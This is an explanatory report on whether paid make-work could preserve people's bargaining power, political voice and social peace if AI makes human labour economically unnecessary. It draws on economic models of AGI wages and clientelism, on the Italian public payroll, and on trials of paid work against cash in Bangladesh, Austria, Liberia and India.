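# Make-work employment as a stabilizer when human labor is economically unnecessary

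## What make-work is and what power it could preserve

Make-work is a paid job that someone creates or keeps for a reason other than the value of its output, such as stability, income or loyalty. Very different regimes have used it. Gulf monarchies have put citizens on oil-funded public payrolls, Soviet planners kept nearly every adult in a job, American railway unions won rules that kept surplus crew on trains, and governments of many kinds have started public works in hard times. The people who ran these arrangements usually wanted to maintain calm or share out income, but a job can also give its holder some leverage over whoever pays the wage. How much leverage make-work provides matters more now that economists are modelling economies in which AI could do nearly all paid work.

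### Telling make-work from other jobs

Most cases can be sorted by asking whether an employer who wanted the same output at the lowest cost would fill the post, whether anyone wants the output, and why someone created the post or chose not to close it.

Public employment is not in itself make-work. A public hospital may lose money on every patient, but a manager ordered to treat the same patients as cheaply as possible would still hire the nurses. Some people prefer a stricter test, under which a job is worth doing only if the market will pay for it. A column in The Japan Times (2016) disputes that test and a related story that economists like to tell. In the usual version, an economist visits a canal project and asks why the men are digging with shovels instead of machines. An official explains that the project is there to provide jobs, and the economist asks why the men don't use spoons,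 since the work would then require even more of them.

Whether a job is make-work depends on what that job adds to the project's output. A project can produce something useful and still employ more people than it needs. If workers dig a canal with spoons, people may want the canal, but no cost-minimising employer would dig it that way. Critics who call job guarantees and public works make-work, and would send people cheques instead, define the term too broadly, because public works can provide things that people want but that are hard to charge for, such as flood walls.

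Motive matters because a post can be idle by accident. A firm may prudently keep spare staff through a slack month because rehiring would cost more. Motive is the hardest of the three to establish, since officials seldom announce that a job exists to keep someone quiet, and most programmes have mixed aims. If an employer keeps a post even when the same output becomes available for less, output was probably not the reason for it.

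Temporary public jobs in a recession are a separate case. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, distinguishes unemployment caused by too little spending (deficient-demand), by a mismatch between workers and jobs (structural), and by the ordinary time it takes to change jobs (frictional). A public programme that hires people to build a road in a slump addresses the first type. The workers' skills are still useful, and private employers will want them again when spending recovers. The US Civil Works Administration, a 1933 stopgap, employed 4.23 million people at its peak, and a programme that large can easily include both useful jobs and useless ones.

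| Post | Would a cost-minimising employer fill it? | Does anyone want the output? | Why does it exist? | Make-work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse in a public hospital | Yes | Yes | To treat patients | No |
| Labourer on a useful road in a recession | Usually | Yes | To build the road and make up for lost private demand | Mostly not |
| Extra crew member under a union contract | No | They want the train, not the extra hand | To protect jobs | Yes |
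| Ministry clerk with no tasks | No | No | To give a citizen an income and a stake in the regime | Yes |

### What "economically unnecessary" means

In the most careful model of this situation, human labour still has some value. *We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI able to do nearly all paid human work. Restrepo defines AGI more strictly, requiring that some finite amount of computing power, or compute, can reproduce what a person does in every kind of valuable work, including physical work. The model assumes that even a therapist's human touch can be reproduced with a very large amount of compute. It also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

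Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing; likely examples are food, energy, logistics, science and security. Supplementary work is valuable, but growth can continue without more of it, as may be true of crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics. Human working hours are roughly fixed while compute can keep growing, so leaving any bottleneck to people alone would eventually hold back the rest of the economy. The economy therefore automates every bottleneck but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people.

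In Restrepo's model, people and machines make each other more productive before AGI. Afterwards, people only add to the stock of compute, and their work is worth the compute it saves. If a task would take 1,000 units of compute an hour, and each unit could produce one cent of output elsewhere, the hourly wage for that task can't exceed $10. People in supplementary jobs earn less than the ceiling for their work, because employers would automate the job at a higher wage. When Restrepo adds AI-driven science to the model, better technology raises the value of compute and of the human work that substitutes for it, but the amount of compute still grows faster than the number of people.

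Labour's share of national income falls towards zero as a result. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. At the upper estimate for one brain, ten billion brains would perform 10²⁸.

None of this makes workers as a group poorer, at least in the basic model. Suppose a small, representative group of them moved to a zone without AGI, where they would produce exactly what they produced before. If that were worth more than their wages in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, which is impossible if the economy already uses its resources efficiently. The argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land and energy are also scarce, workers in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this would do limited damage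 to wages, since AGI would also help expand the supply of both.

An essay from the research group Epoch AI is much less optimistic on this point. AGI would hugely increase the supply of labour, and if factories, railways or land cannot grow as fast, each additional worker, human or artificial, adds less to output. Rapid innovation could offset the effect for years, but innovation has physical limits and the amount of land is fixed. The essay estimates the chance that human wages crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Comparative advantage, the principle that even a less able party gains by specialising and trading, does not protect workers, because it guarantees that some trade is worthwhile but not that the wage will buy food. People could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

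The disagreement is about the level of wages, but power depends more on whether the economy needs people's labour. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed." Labour is economically unnecessary, as the term is used here, when withdrawing it would hardly change what the economy produces. This condition could arrive unevenly. If algorithms are the constraint on automation, Restrepo expects sudden wage drops for some workers and large temporary premiums for those whose tasks can't yet be automated. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo's paper for defining AGI in economic terms and describe its predictions as striking ones about a world where computing resources are abundant. People still have bargaining power while those resources are scarce.

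A job in such an economy therefore need not be make-work. If a restaurant hires a pianist because diners enjoy a human player, the pianist has a real job, though a poorly protected one. A job is make-work when the wage is more than the same output would cost from compute, or when nobody wants the output, and someone covers the difference for another reason.

### Bargaining power and political voice

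Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms because refusing to cooperate would hurt the other side. Political voice is the ability to influence those who govern by voting, organising, complaining or protesting. They often go together, since a union can both strike and canvass, but either can exist alone. A foreign crane operator without a vote can help to close a port, and a pensioner with no work to withhold can help to vote a government out. Like the pensioner, the ministry clerk with no tasks has little bargaining power but may still have a political voice.

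Bargaining power depends heavily on the outside option, which is what a worker would live on if the present job ended: another job, unemployment benefit, savings, family. This is why low unemployment, as the Economic Policy Institute notes, gives workers more leverage and tends to speed up wage growth. A simple formula puts the pieces together:

**wage = b + β(y + s − b)**

Here b is the outside option, y is the value of the worker's output, s is the political value of the job, and β is the worker's share of whatever the job yields above b. Political value means what a ruler or employer gains from the jobholder's loyalty or quiet, apart from any output. The standard version, known as Nash bargaining, has no s. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, by Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, gives the wage as the outside option plus the worker's share of the surplus. The s term is this report's addition,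 and the numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose the worker's outside option, b, is 40 and the worker's share of the surplus, β, is 0.5. A needed worker produces y = 100 and has no political value, so s = 0. The surplus over the outside option is 60, the worker gets half of it, and the wage is 70. A make-work worker produces nothing but is worth s = 60 to the ruler, so the surplus is 20 and the wage is 50. If the ruler comes to feel safer and s falls to 45, the wage falls to 42.5. If s falls below 40, there is no surplus to share and the job ends.

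The two workers differ more in leverage than in wages. If the needed worker walks out, the employer loses 100 of output and saves 70 in pay, a net loss of 30. If the make-work worker walks out, the ruler is worse off by 10, or by 2.5 once s has fallen to 45. The value of s depends on the ruler's estimate of the danger, which can change even if the worker's behavior doesn't.

Restrepo's ceiling fits into the same arithmetic. Suppose compute could do the needed worker's job for 55. A walkout now costs the employer 55 for the replacement instead of 100 in lost output, so 55 replaces y and the bargained wage falls to 47.5. In Restrepo's competitive market, employers would bid the wage up to the full 55. The bargained wage is less than the make-work worker first earned, even though customers value the needed worker's output as much as before, so political value could, for a time, be worth more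 to a worker than usefulness.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the formula. A half share is high. Jäger and colleagues, drawing on studies of how much of a firm's gains reach its workers, set the share at about 0.1. At that value, the needed worker earns 46 and the make-work worker 42, both close to their outside option. The same research also casts doubt on the role of b. Austria raised unemployment benefits for some workers and not for others in four reforms between 1976 and 2001. Under the standard formula, wages should have risen by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit, but the measured rise was less than one cent.

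Jäger and colleagues consider it a promising explanation that the threat in wage talks is delay, with neither side expecting the worker to leave. If so, make-work looks like an even weaker source of bargaining power. A stoppage by needed workers reduces output every day it lasts, but people who produce nothing can only cause a disturbance. The Austrian workers held ordinary jobs, so applying the finding to a political payroll is guesswork. Still, it suggests that holders of make-work would have to rely on causing trouble, which would make their bargaining power similar to political voice.

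### The worry, and where things stand

Rulers and firms have had to take some account of ordinary people partly because they needed their labour. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, predicts that such systems will make employers less reliant on human labour and less responsive to its needs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a related argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine about an "intelligence curse", named after the resource curse of countries that live off oil or minerals. They argue that owners of capital could produce wealth by renting AI workers, much as a mine yields wealth with little help from the population. Writers on gradual disempowerment also fear that people could slowly lose influence over the state as well as the economy. A government facing this prospect might well keep people employed to maintain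 stability. Would those jobs preserve any influence for the people in them, or only provide an income for as long as somebody finds it worth paying?

Human labor is still economically necessary. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) had put October's rate at 4.1%. But hiring is weak. Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that they grew by an average of 71,000 jobs a month for the year and that 61.8% of adults were in the labor force.

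The unemployment rate is an imperfect gauge here because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the November fall came from people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over the year. Economists interpret this differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, whom Rainey quotes, thinks the economy is at or very near full employment and short of people to hire. Unemployment can also stay steady despite slow job growth because fewer immigrants are arriving.

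A low unemployment rate could also hide make-work, since a state that employed every displaced worker would report almost no unemployment. Make-work isn't what is keeping the American rate low, because government employment fell by 12,000 in November while private employment rose by 6,000. But workers aren't benefiting from being scarce either. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year, according to Rainey, while prices rose 3.7%.

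## Why governments hand out jobs instead of cash

Cash is usually the cheaper way to support someone. A government that pays a clerk to sit in a ministry must also pay for the desk and the supervisor, and the country loses whatever the clerk could have produced elsewhere. A cheque for the same amount would leave the clerk just as well off and free to take other work. Economists have mostly explained the preference for jobs by how it benefits the politicians who hand them out. These explanations differ on how valuable the work itself has to be, so not all of them apply to make-work.

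### A promise that both sides can believe

No court will enforce a deal in which a politician buys a citizen's vote. If the politician pays first, the voter can take the money and vote for someone else, and if the voter goes first, the politician can win and refuse to pay. James Robinson and Thierry Verdier, in *The Political Economy of Clientelism* (2013), argue that a public job can solve both problems. A job suits clientelism, the exchange of personal favours for political support, because a patron can give it to one person and not to the neighbour, and can later take it away. It is harder to explain why a politician who has already won would still want to hand the job over.

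Robinson and Verdier's answer starts from the fact that employers can't always tell whether their employees are working. Effort has a cost ψ to the employee, and the employer observes it only with probability q. An employee who works gets the wage w minus ψ. An employee who idles keeps the wage only if the employer doesn't notice, and so expects (1 − q)w. Working is the better choice when qw is at least ψ, so the lowest wage that motivates work is ψ/q. Unless supervision is perfect, this wage is higher than the cost of the effort. The employee keeps the difference, which economists call a rent, and the employer accepts this because an employee paid less would idle.

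Politicians are not equally good at supervising a given voter. Patrons often recruit from their own kin or ethnic group, where they may hear sooner if someone is slacking. If R is the value of the employee's output, a politician gains by hiring whenever R is greater than ψ/q. The job therefore ties the voter to the incumbent when

**1/q(rival) > R/ψ > 1/q(incumbent)**

If ψ = 10 and R = 15, and q is 0.8 for the incumbent and 0.4 for the rival, the incumbent has to pay 12.5 and gains 2.5. The rival would have to pay 25 and would lose 10, so won't hire this voter. The voter can therefore expect the job, and its rent of 2.5, only if the incumbent wins. A promise of 2.5 in cash would be worth much less, because a politician who has already won gains nothing by paying it.

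Politicians can exchange jobs for votes even when the ballot is secret. Robinson, Torvik and Verdier (2013) point out in *Political foundations of the resource curse* that a voter who can get a job from only one patron sincerely wants that patron to win, so nobody needs to check the vote.

### When the job produces nothing

By the same arithmetic, an offer of make-work is no more believable than an offer of cash. If R falls to 5 and nothing else changes, the incumbent still has to pay 12.5 to get any effort and so loses 7.5 on each hire. A politician who had won would rather break the promise, and voters can see that in advance. Perfect supervision wouldn't help, since the wage would still be 10. This is a fairly direct inference from Robinson and Verdier's condition. A post with no duties fails for a different reason: there is no effort to reward, so the politician doesn't need to concede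 a rent.

The job in the original example was hardly make-work, since the incumbent got back more than the wage. The country might still have lost if the employee could have produced more in a private firm.

A patron can use even a worthless job to control its holder if the patron can see how the holder behaves politically and take the job away as punishment. Robinson and colleagues mention the political scientist Giovanni Sartori's claim that votes in Italy could be observed under the electoral rules in force before 1992. Even when votes are observable, the threat works only if rival politicians can't or won't promise to keep the worker on. The worker gets very little from this arrangement beyond the wage.

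An incumbent can also hire people before the election, in a way that is costly to undo. Robinson and colleagues model an incumbent who controls a natural resource and can either consume the income or spend it on public jobs. They assume that these jobs produce nothing and that each additional employee makes re-election more likely. The incumbent keeps hiring until the expected cost of one more employee, whose wage is paid now and again after a victory, equals the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the value of holding office.

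The political value of a job depends on how much the office that the jobholder helps to secure is worth, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the wage is 1, 200 people are already on the payroll, and the government has a 60% chance of victory and would receive resource income of 1,000 in the next term. One more employee costs 1.6 in expected wages. Office is worth 800 after the existing wage bill, so the hire makes sense if it raises the chance of winning by more than 0.2 percentage points. If the expected income drops to 500, office is worth only 300 and the hire has to add more than half a point.

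Robinson and colleagues therefore predict that a rise in the resource price that is lasting, or that everyone expects, will make office more valuable and expand the public payroll. A temporary rise should make office less valuable and shrink the payroll, because the incumbent sells more of the resource at once and leaves less for whoever holds office later. They expect a similar logic in dictatorships, since dictators also need support, and this is one possible explanation for why the Gulf monarchies hire their citizens.

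The theory's weak point is its assumption that a re-elected incumbent won't fire everyone. In a 2006 paper, Robinson, Torvik and Verdier derived this from the politician's concern for members of the same group and from the cost of firing. In a 2013 note, they concede that the derivation fails once they describe the politician's interests more sensibly. They suggest that Robinson and Verdier's mechanism might repair it, but that mechanism requires the employee to produce something. So the theory allows for zero-output jobs that buy support, but doesn't yet give a good reason for the winner to keep paying for them.

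### Jobs that keep a group large

*Inefficient Redistribution* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) offers a different explanation, in which the people who receive the support choose its form. It begins with farm subsidies. Paying existing farmers directly would raise their incomes at less cost than propping up crop prices, yet farmers have repeatedly campaigned for price supports. Higher crop prices attract new farmers, which cash for existing farmers does not, and they also discourage people from leaving. If a group's power depends on its size, and today's government can't bind the next one to keep paying, the group may prefer the wasteful subsidy because it keeps up the group's numbers.

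In the model, farmers can tax manufacturers, and the tax depends on the farmers' share of the population. At or below a lower threshold, n−, farmers have no power and the tax is zero. At or above an upper threshold, n+, they can impose the maximum tax. New workers choose one sector permanently. Without an incentive to farm, they would all choose manufacturing, where they produce more.

In a hypothetical country with 48 farmers and 42 manufacturers, ten young people are about to choose an occupation. Farmers can levy the full tax if they make up at least 50% of the workforce (n+), but they lose everything if their share falls to 48% (n−). They are 53% today, but will be 48% if all ten newcomers choose manufacturing, so they need two recruits. If a manufacturer produces 10 in each of two periods, a farmer produces 8, and the maximum tax is 1.5, each recruit gives up 4 of output over the two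 periods. The recruit also avoids a tax of 1.5 and later collects a transfer of 1.5, so a subsidy of 1 makes up the difference.

Recruiting the two newcomers costs each older farmer about 0.04 and preserves a transfer of 1.5, while the country loses 8 of output. But newcomers who thought the farmers were about to lose power anyway would want a much larger subsidy.

| Farmers' share of the workforce today | Their power in the next period | How they take the money |
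|---|---|---|
| 48% or less | None | They receive nothing |
| Between 48% and 55.6% | Depends on recruits | Partly as subsidies that draw people in, if recruits add enough power |
| Above 55.6% | Secure without recruits | Cash |

The upper limit in the table is higher than n+ because the farmers' share will be diluted as the workforce grows from 90 to 100. To make up half of the 100 workers later, they need to be 50 of the 90 now. Acemoglu and Robinson's main result is that waste appears in the middle range, where power is contested. A group that is certain to stay in power doesn't need to recruit, so it takes the cash.

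Acemoglu and Robinson apply the same reasoning to laws that make dismissal expensive. Suppose a union can push up wages only while it has a certain number of members, and some of them work for firms that are losing money. If the firms could dismiss them cheaply, many would find work in other industries and leave the union, which might then have too few members to raise wages. The union therefore has a reason to defend jobs that an employer minimising costs would cut, even if its members would be better off with a direct payment and a new job. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the political scientist Miriam Golden, who found that unions will accept some job losses but strike when the losses endanger the union itself.

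Acemoglu and Robinson's model is the best formal argument that make-work could preserve a group's power. In Robinson and Verdier's model, a job with too little output stops being credible. Acemoglu and Robinson's farmers are less productive than they would be elsewhere, but they keep their influence because it comes from their numbers. However, they choose the subsidy while they still have power. A group that has already shrunk below the threshold n− can't use make-work to regain its size, and would have to hope that someone else wanted it to be larger.

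The argument also doesn't strictly require jobs. In the basic model, a fixed payment to everyone who farms would hold the group together just as well as a price subsidy, because people would lose the money if they left. Cash unemployment benefits similarly strengthened unions that administered them. Unions have managed unemployment insurance in Belgium and most of Scandinavia, and in 1934 Sweden began to subsidise union-run funds, which gave workers a direct reason to join the unions.

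### Whether size brings power

Some groups seem to have reasoned as Acemoglu and Robinson describe. In the early 1960s the French government tried to lower farm prices and merge small farms. The larger farmers, who controlled the main farmers' federation, opposed both changes. S. H. Franklin, a historian of the European peasantry whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, thought that high prices served the large farmers partly by keeping the peasants numerous and therefore important in elections. A 1995 French law went further and set a goal of establishing 15,000 young farmers a year.

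It is less certain that larger groups have more influence. Some of the empirical studies that Acemoglu and Robinson review find that smaller groups receive larger transfers, but most find that larger groups do better. Tosini and Tower, for example, studied votes in the US Congress on a 1985 textile bill and found that the share of textile and clothing workers in a member's district or state was the most significant influence. The National Rifle Association, a gun lobby, grew from one million members in 1977 to 2.6 million in 1983 and became a national force over the same years. American farmers lost influence in Congress as people moved off the land.

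These cases are suggestive, but influence may also attract members, as Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge. An older objection comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that large groups are harder to organise because each member is tempted to leave the effort to others. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that this difficulty doesn't make small groups stronger, and that a large group that overcomes it may be very powerful. Putting people on one employer's payroll might help them organise, but it also gives the employer a way to punish the organisers.

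The assumption that larger groups have more political power is weakest where rulers don't depend on votes. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that size can be a liability in undemocratic societies because a large group is an attractive source of tax revenue, citing the heavily taxed farmers of Soviet Russia and parts of Africa. People in make-work produce little to tax, so a ruler who doesn't need their votes would see a larger payroll mostly as an added expense, unless the people on it could cause serious trouble. The evidence above also doesn't cover people whose work nobody needed, since the farmers and textile workers who had votes also produced useful goods. The voting behaviour of people on state payrolls is a better test of whether numbers alone are enough.

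### Redistribution in disguise

A politician may also choose jobs because voters would object to cash. Chicago school economists have tended to argue that political competition pushes politicians towards efficient transfers, since wasteful ones give up gains that could have been shared. The Virginia school holds that politicians can use disguised transfers because voters are poorly informed. Coate and Morris (1995), in *On the Form of Transfers to Special Interests*, show that disguised transfers can fool even fully rational voters if they are unsure both whether a policy is useful and whether the politician is honest.

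Suppose voters believe that half of all politicians serve the public and half serve a favoured group, and that schools need more teachers half of the time. An honest politician hires teachers only when schools need them, and a partisan one hires them regardless. Voters who see the hiring but can't judge the need should put the chance that the politician is honest at one in three. If the politician had sent the favoured group a cheque instead, they would have put it at zero. The numbers are illustrative, but this difference is why a partisan politician might accept the waste of hiring teachers whom schools don't need.

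Acemoglu and Robinson object that the wish to disguise redistribution can explain only policies that could be efficient in some circumstances, since voters would see through the rest. Hiring teachers and police officers easily meets that condition, but staffing a ministry with clerks who have no tasks does not. If everyone came to know that a whole category of work was unnecessary, jobs in it would no longer disguise redistribution.

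Italy in the 1990s is the best-measured case. *Redistribution Through Public Employment* (Alesina, Danninger and Rostagno, 2001) estimated how much of the public wage bill in the poorer South was effectively a subsidy from the North. It compared the number of public employees in the South with the number expected under northern patterns, and their pay with what they would have earned if it had reflected the South's lower prices or private wages. Depending on the benchmark, 20% to 55% of the jobs were in excess, and pay was about 11% to 18% too high.

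To avoid double counting, they added the share of excess jobs to the overpayment on the remaining jobs. If 41% of jobs are excess and pay is 14.5% too high, both roughly the middle of their preferred ranges, the subsidy is 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.145, or about half of the wage bill. The full range is 30% to 65%.

That doesn't mean that half of the South's public employees were in make-work, because part of the subsidy was higher pay for jobs that the benchmark counted as necessary, and "excess" meant only more than the northern pattern would imply. For example, the South had more children, and its additional teachers kept class sizes close to those in the North. The number of tax inspectors is harder to justify. About 25,000 inspectors in the North collected 213 trillion lire in 1996, while a similar number in the South collected 34 trillion. Lower incomes explain some of that gap, but tax evasion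 was also worse in the South despite the similar number of inspectors.

The motive for the subsidy is less clear than its size. National pay scales could have produced much of it by accident, and public jobs may have substituted for cash benefits because Italy's welfare system did little for people who were temporarily out of work. Alesina and colleagues suspect a political motive because nobody tried to vary public pay by region and because northern voters might have rejected an open transfer to the south. Evidence from the United States is similarly circumstantial. *Redistributive public employment* (Alesina, Baqir and Easterly, 2000) found that city governments employed more people where income inequality and ethnic fragmentation were greater.

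Public-sector unions in the South were strong enough to protect job security, though not always real wages, so the payroll was slow to shrink once it had grown. But southern public employees earned about 25% more than comparable workers in private services, compared with 7% in the North, and private jobs were scarce, so losing their jobs would have been very costly. Public employees were also much less likely than others to look for different work. The jobs gave them political influence as a group but may have left each of them with poor alternatives.

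### What cash does to a patron

Governments may avoid cash out of self-interest. Drazen and Limão (2004), in *Government Gains from Self-Restraint*, propose that a government can strengthen its bargaining position against interest groups by limiting its use of cash transfers. Local politicians may fear that people with a secure income will stop needing favours.

Bolsa Família, Brazil's large cash programme for poor families, gave recipients political voice, though not bargaining power, by keeping payments out of the hands of local politicians. *Cash transfers, clientelism, and political enfranchisement* (Frey, 2019) found that the programme reduced sitting mayors' electoral advantage and support for clientelistic parties. Elections also became more competitive and attracted better candidates, and incumbents spent more on redistribution.

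Phillips (2025) separated the effect on recipients from the effect on everyone else by comparing beneficiaries with people on the waiting list. The money made recipients more hostile to clientelism, yet they voted no differently from those still waiting. As the programme expanded, both groups turned against local incumbents. Phillips suggests that voters resist a patron more easily when they expect others to do the same. If so, cash may have some of the collective effect that Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to group size.

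Help other than money can also make people less dependent on a patron. *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial that built water cisterns for some households in drought-prone parts of Brazil. The cisterns made those households' lives less precarious, and they asked politicians for fewer private favours. A cistern, like a payment no mayor controls, gives people more to fall back on if they offend a patron. A cheque the mayor could cancel would leave them about as exposed as a job the mayor could take away.

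## Whether unneeded work keeps the peace

Unneeded jobs paid for by the government could help keep the peace in at least four ways. A wage gives people something to live on, so they have less reason to steal or to fight for money. Work leaves them less time to make trouble. A job may also give them more self-respect, and they may behave well to keep it. Cash payments with no work attached would provide the income just as well, so the case for paying people to work depends mostly on the other three effects.

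| How a job might calm people | Could cash do the same? | What would weaken the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Yes | Pay that is too low or too irregular to live on |
| Occupied time | No | A post with few hours or nothing to do |
| Self-respect | Probably not | Knowing that nobody needs the work |
| Fear of losing the post | Only if someone could stop the payments | A post for life |

Most of the evidence is about either wellbeing or violence, and very little of it is about jobs that workers knew were useless.

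### Paid work compared with cash

The best comparison of work with cash comes from the Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh, where refugees have no legal right to work. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly divided 745 adults into three groups for eight weeks. One group walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded what their neighbours were doing. They worked about two and a half hours a day, on average three days a week, and earned $5.30 a week. A second group received the same money for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a third received $0.60 for the survey.

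The jobs were make-work in the sense used here, because the researchers created them to learn how employment affects people. But the workers didn't see them that way, since the researchers had told them that aid organisations could provide better services if they knew how refugees spent their time.

Work raised an index of wellbeing by 0.21 units, while cash raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from no effect. The index combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, social contact, and people's sense of control and stability. Among the workers, depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations. At about the same time, another team found that a year of weekly counselling sessions reduced depression among Rohingya mothers by 0.15 standard deviations.

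After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked what pay they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. More than half preferred unpaid work to $2.50 for answering a short survey, although the average refugee had about $2.50 in savings. In the abstract of the published version, Hussam and colleagues report that 66% would give up cash to keep working for free.

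Income can't explain the gap between the two groups, because they received the same amount and spent it in much the same way. Fear of dismissal can't explain it either, since the workers were never at risk of losing their jobs. It is less clear whether keeping busy explains it. The workers reported spending their days much as the cash group did, and people who had been most idle beforehand gained no more than the others. But the work must have taken time from other activities. Hussam and colleagues suspect that it took a few minutes from each of many activities, which people would hardly remember in a survey.

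Self-respect has the most support. The researchers asked people to rank themselves against the most valued member of their family, and work raised this ranking by 0.17 standard deviations more than cash did. Almost all of the difference came from men, who ranked themselves higher with a job and lower with only the cash, while women ranked themselves higher with either. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers couldn't randomise how useful people felt. Wellbeing also fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation with each day since a worker's last shift. The benefit therefore seems to come from doing the work, so a ministry clerk with nothing to do might get much less of it.

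An eight-week trial in a refugee camp is limited evidence about payrolls that last for decades. A longer trial took place in Austria, a rich country. In 2020, the regional employment service began to offer a guaranteed job to everyone in the municipality of Gramatneusiedl who had been out of work for at least nine months. Gramatneusiedl includes Marienthal, a factory town where most people had lost their jobs by the 1930s, when the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and colleagues documented how badly unemployment affected them.

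Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one member of each pair to start work four months before the other. They surveyed both groups when only the early group had started. On a scale from 0 to 1, wellbeing averaged 0.73 in the early group and 0.58 among those still waiting, and social recognition averaged 0.75 and 0.62. Only about 20 people in each group answered the survey, and the differences in anxiety and depression were too small to be conclusive with so few responses. A year later, participants were still doing better on many of these measures than unemployed people in similar towns.

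The trial could not separate the effects of work from those of income, because the early group averaged €1,280 a month and the other group €888. Kasy and Lehner think it unlikely that the extra money explains such large effects, and they cite studies in which cash alone did little for wellbeing. But relief from financial strain was one of the clearest improvements, so the money probably explains some of the effect. The trial provides little evidence about fear of losing a job, since participants could decline one without penalty and the programme ran for more than three years.

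It also can't show what pointless work would do, because the jobs were useful. Participants restored furniture, tended public gardens and looked after elderly residents, and the organisers fitted the jobs to each person's skills and health. The programme was also cheap, partly because the work brought in some revenue. Until the end of 2022 it cost €388 a month more per participant than ordinary support, and participants' incomes were €390 higher, so raising their incomes by the same amount with cash payments would have cost about as much.

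Neither trial measured protest, and happier people are not necessarily more obedient. Kasy and Lehner cite a 1938 review of more than 100 studies, which concluded that unemployment had generally made people apathetic rather than radical. If that still holds, many unemployed people are already unlikely to protest. A job that restored their energy and put them in daily contact with others could even make them more likely to organise.

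### Violence and crime

The studies that do measure disorder mostly point to income as the stabilizing factor. In Liberia, a charity offered farming training and start-up capital to former fighters and other men affected by the civil war. The trial covered 1,123 men in 138 communities, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*. Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion*, found that 14 months after the programme ended, men who had accepted the offer were doing more farm work, earning more from it and spending less time on illicit activities. A war in a neighbouring country had meanwhile created demand for mercenaries. In a 2014 draft, Blattman and Annan report that the men in the programme had 24% less to do with the recruiters.

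Training without capital seems to have achieved little. The men who changed most were some who had not received their capital and were expecting a cash payment later. Blattman and Annan infer that men respond to small changes in what peaceful work pays, and especially to ongoing or future rewards. This is the closest evidence in these studies on whether fear of losing a job keeps people peaceful, because the men may have stayed out of trouble to protect a payment, although that payment was cash and the men were not on a payroll.

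India's rural job guarantee is closer to the subject, since it promises 100 days of paid public work a year. Bad weather reduces rural incomes, and in many countries this leads to more conflict. Fetzer (2020), in *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict*, found that the guarantee weakened this link by giving people another source of income in bad years. In an earlier version of the study, Fetzer drew the stronger conclusion that insurgent violence no longer depended on income once the scheme was in place.

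The guarantee also stabilised farm wages. According to a summary of *Can Workfare Programs Moderate Conflict*, this benefited people who never enrolled. The scheme can't have occupied their time or given them the self-respect of a job, so any calming effect on them must have come through income. But Fetzer didn't compare the guarantee with cash, and cash that reached people whenever the rains failed might have worked as well.

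Some evidence that keeping people occupied reduces crime comes from the United States in the 1930s. President Franklin Roosevelt argued that the government's relief programmes had "struck at the roots of crime" by giving needy families enough to live on. *Striking at the Roots of Crime* (Fishback, Johnson and Kantor, 2010) tested this by comparing relief spending and crime rates in 81 large cities from 1930 to 1940. It estimated that 10% more relief spending reduced property crime by about 1.5%.

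Some of this relief was cash and some was paid work. In *Striking at the Roots of Crime*, Fishback and colleagues cautiously suggest that work may have reduced crime more than cash did because it left people with less free time. This doesn't fit easily with the Rohingya trial, where employment hardly changed how people said they spent their days. But the job in that trial took only two and a half hours a day, so it is a weak test of whether work keeps people too busy for crime.

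In the wellbeing trials, work did far more than cash for the refugees' state of mind, but in the studies of violence, income can explain most of the reduction. These findings may both be right, because a person can be miserable without stealing or joining a militia. None of the studies of violence compared a job with the same amount of cash, so a special effect of work could have gone unnoticed. There is little evidence that jobs keep order better than payments do, but a government that cares how people feel has a stronger reason to pay for work.

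### When people think their job is pointless

The anthropologist David Graeber thought that pointless work has a political function. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), he imagines a feudal lord whose mansion attracts runaways, orphans and other displaced people because it has food. If the lord drives them away, they may become a political threat, so the obvious solution is to put them in uniform and give them some minor or unnecessary task. Graeber suspected that modern economies do something similar, and that the ruling class sees a contented population with free time as a danger. In this theory, work keeps the peace by occupying people's time, though the uniform may also give them a little self-respect.

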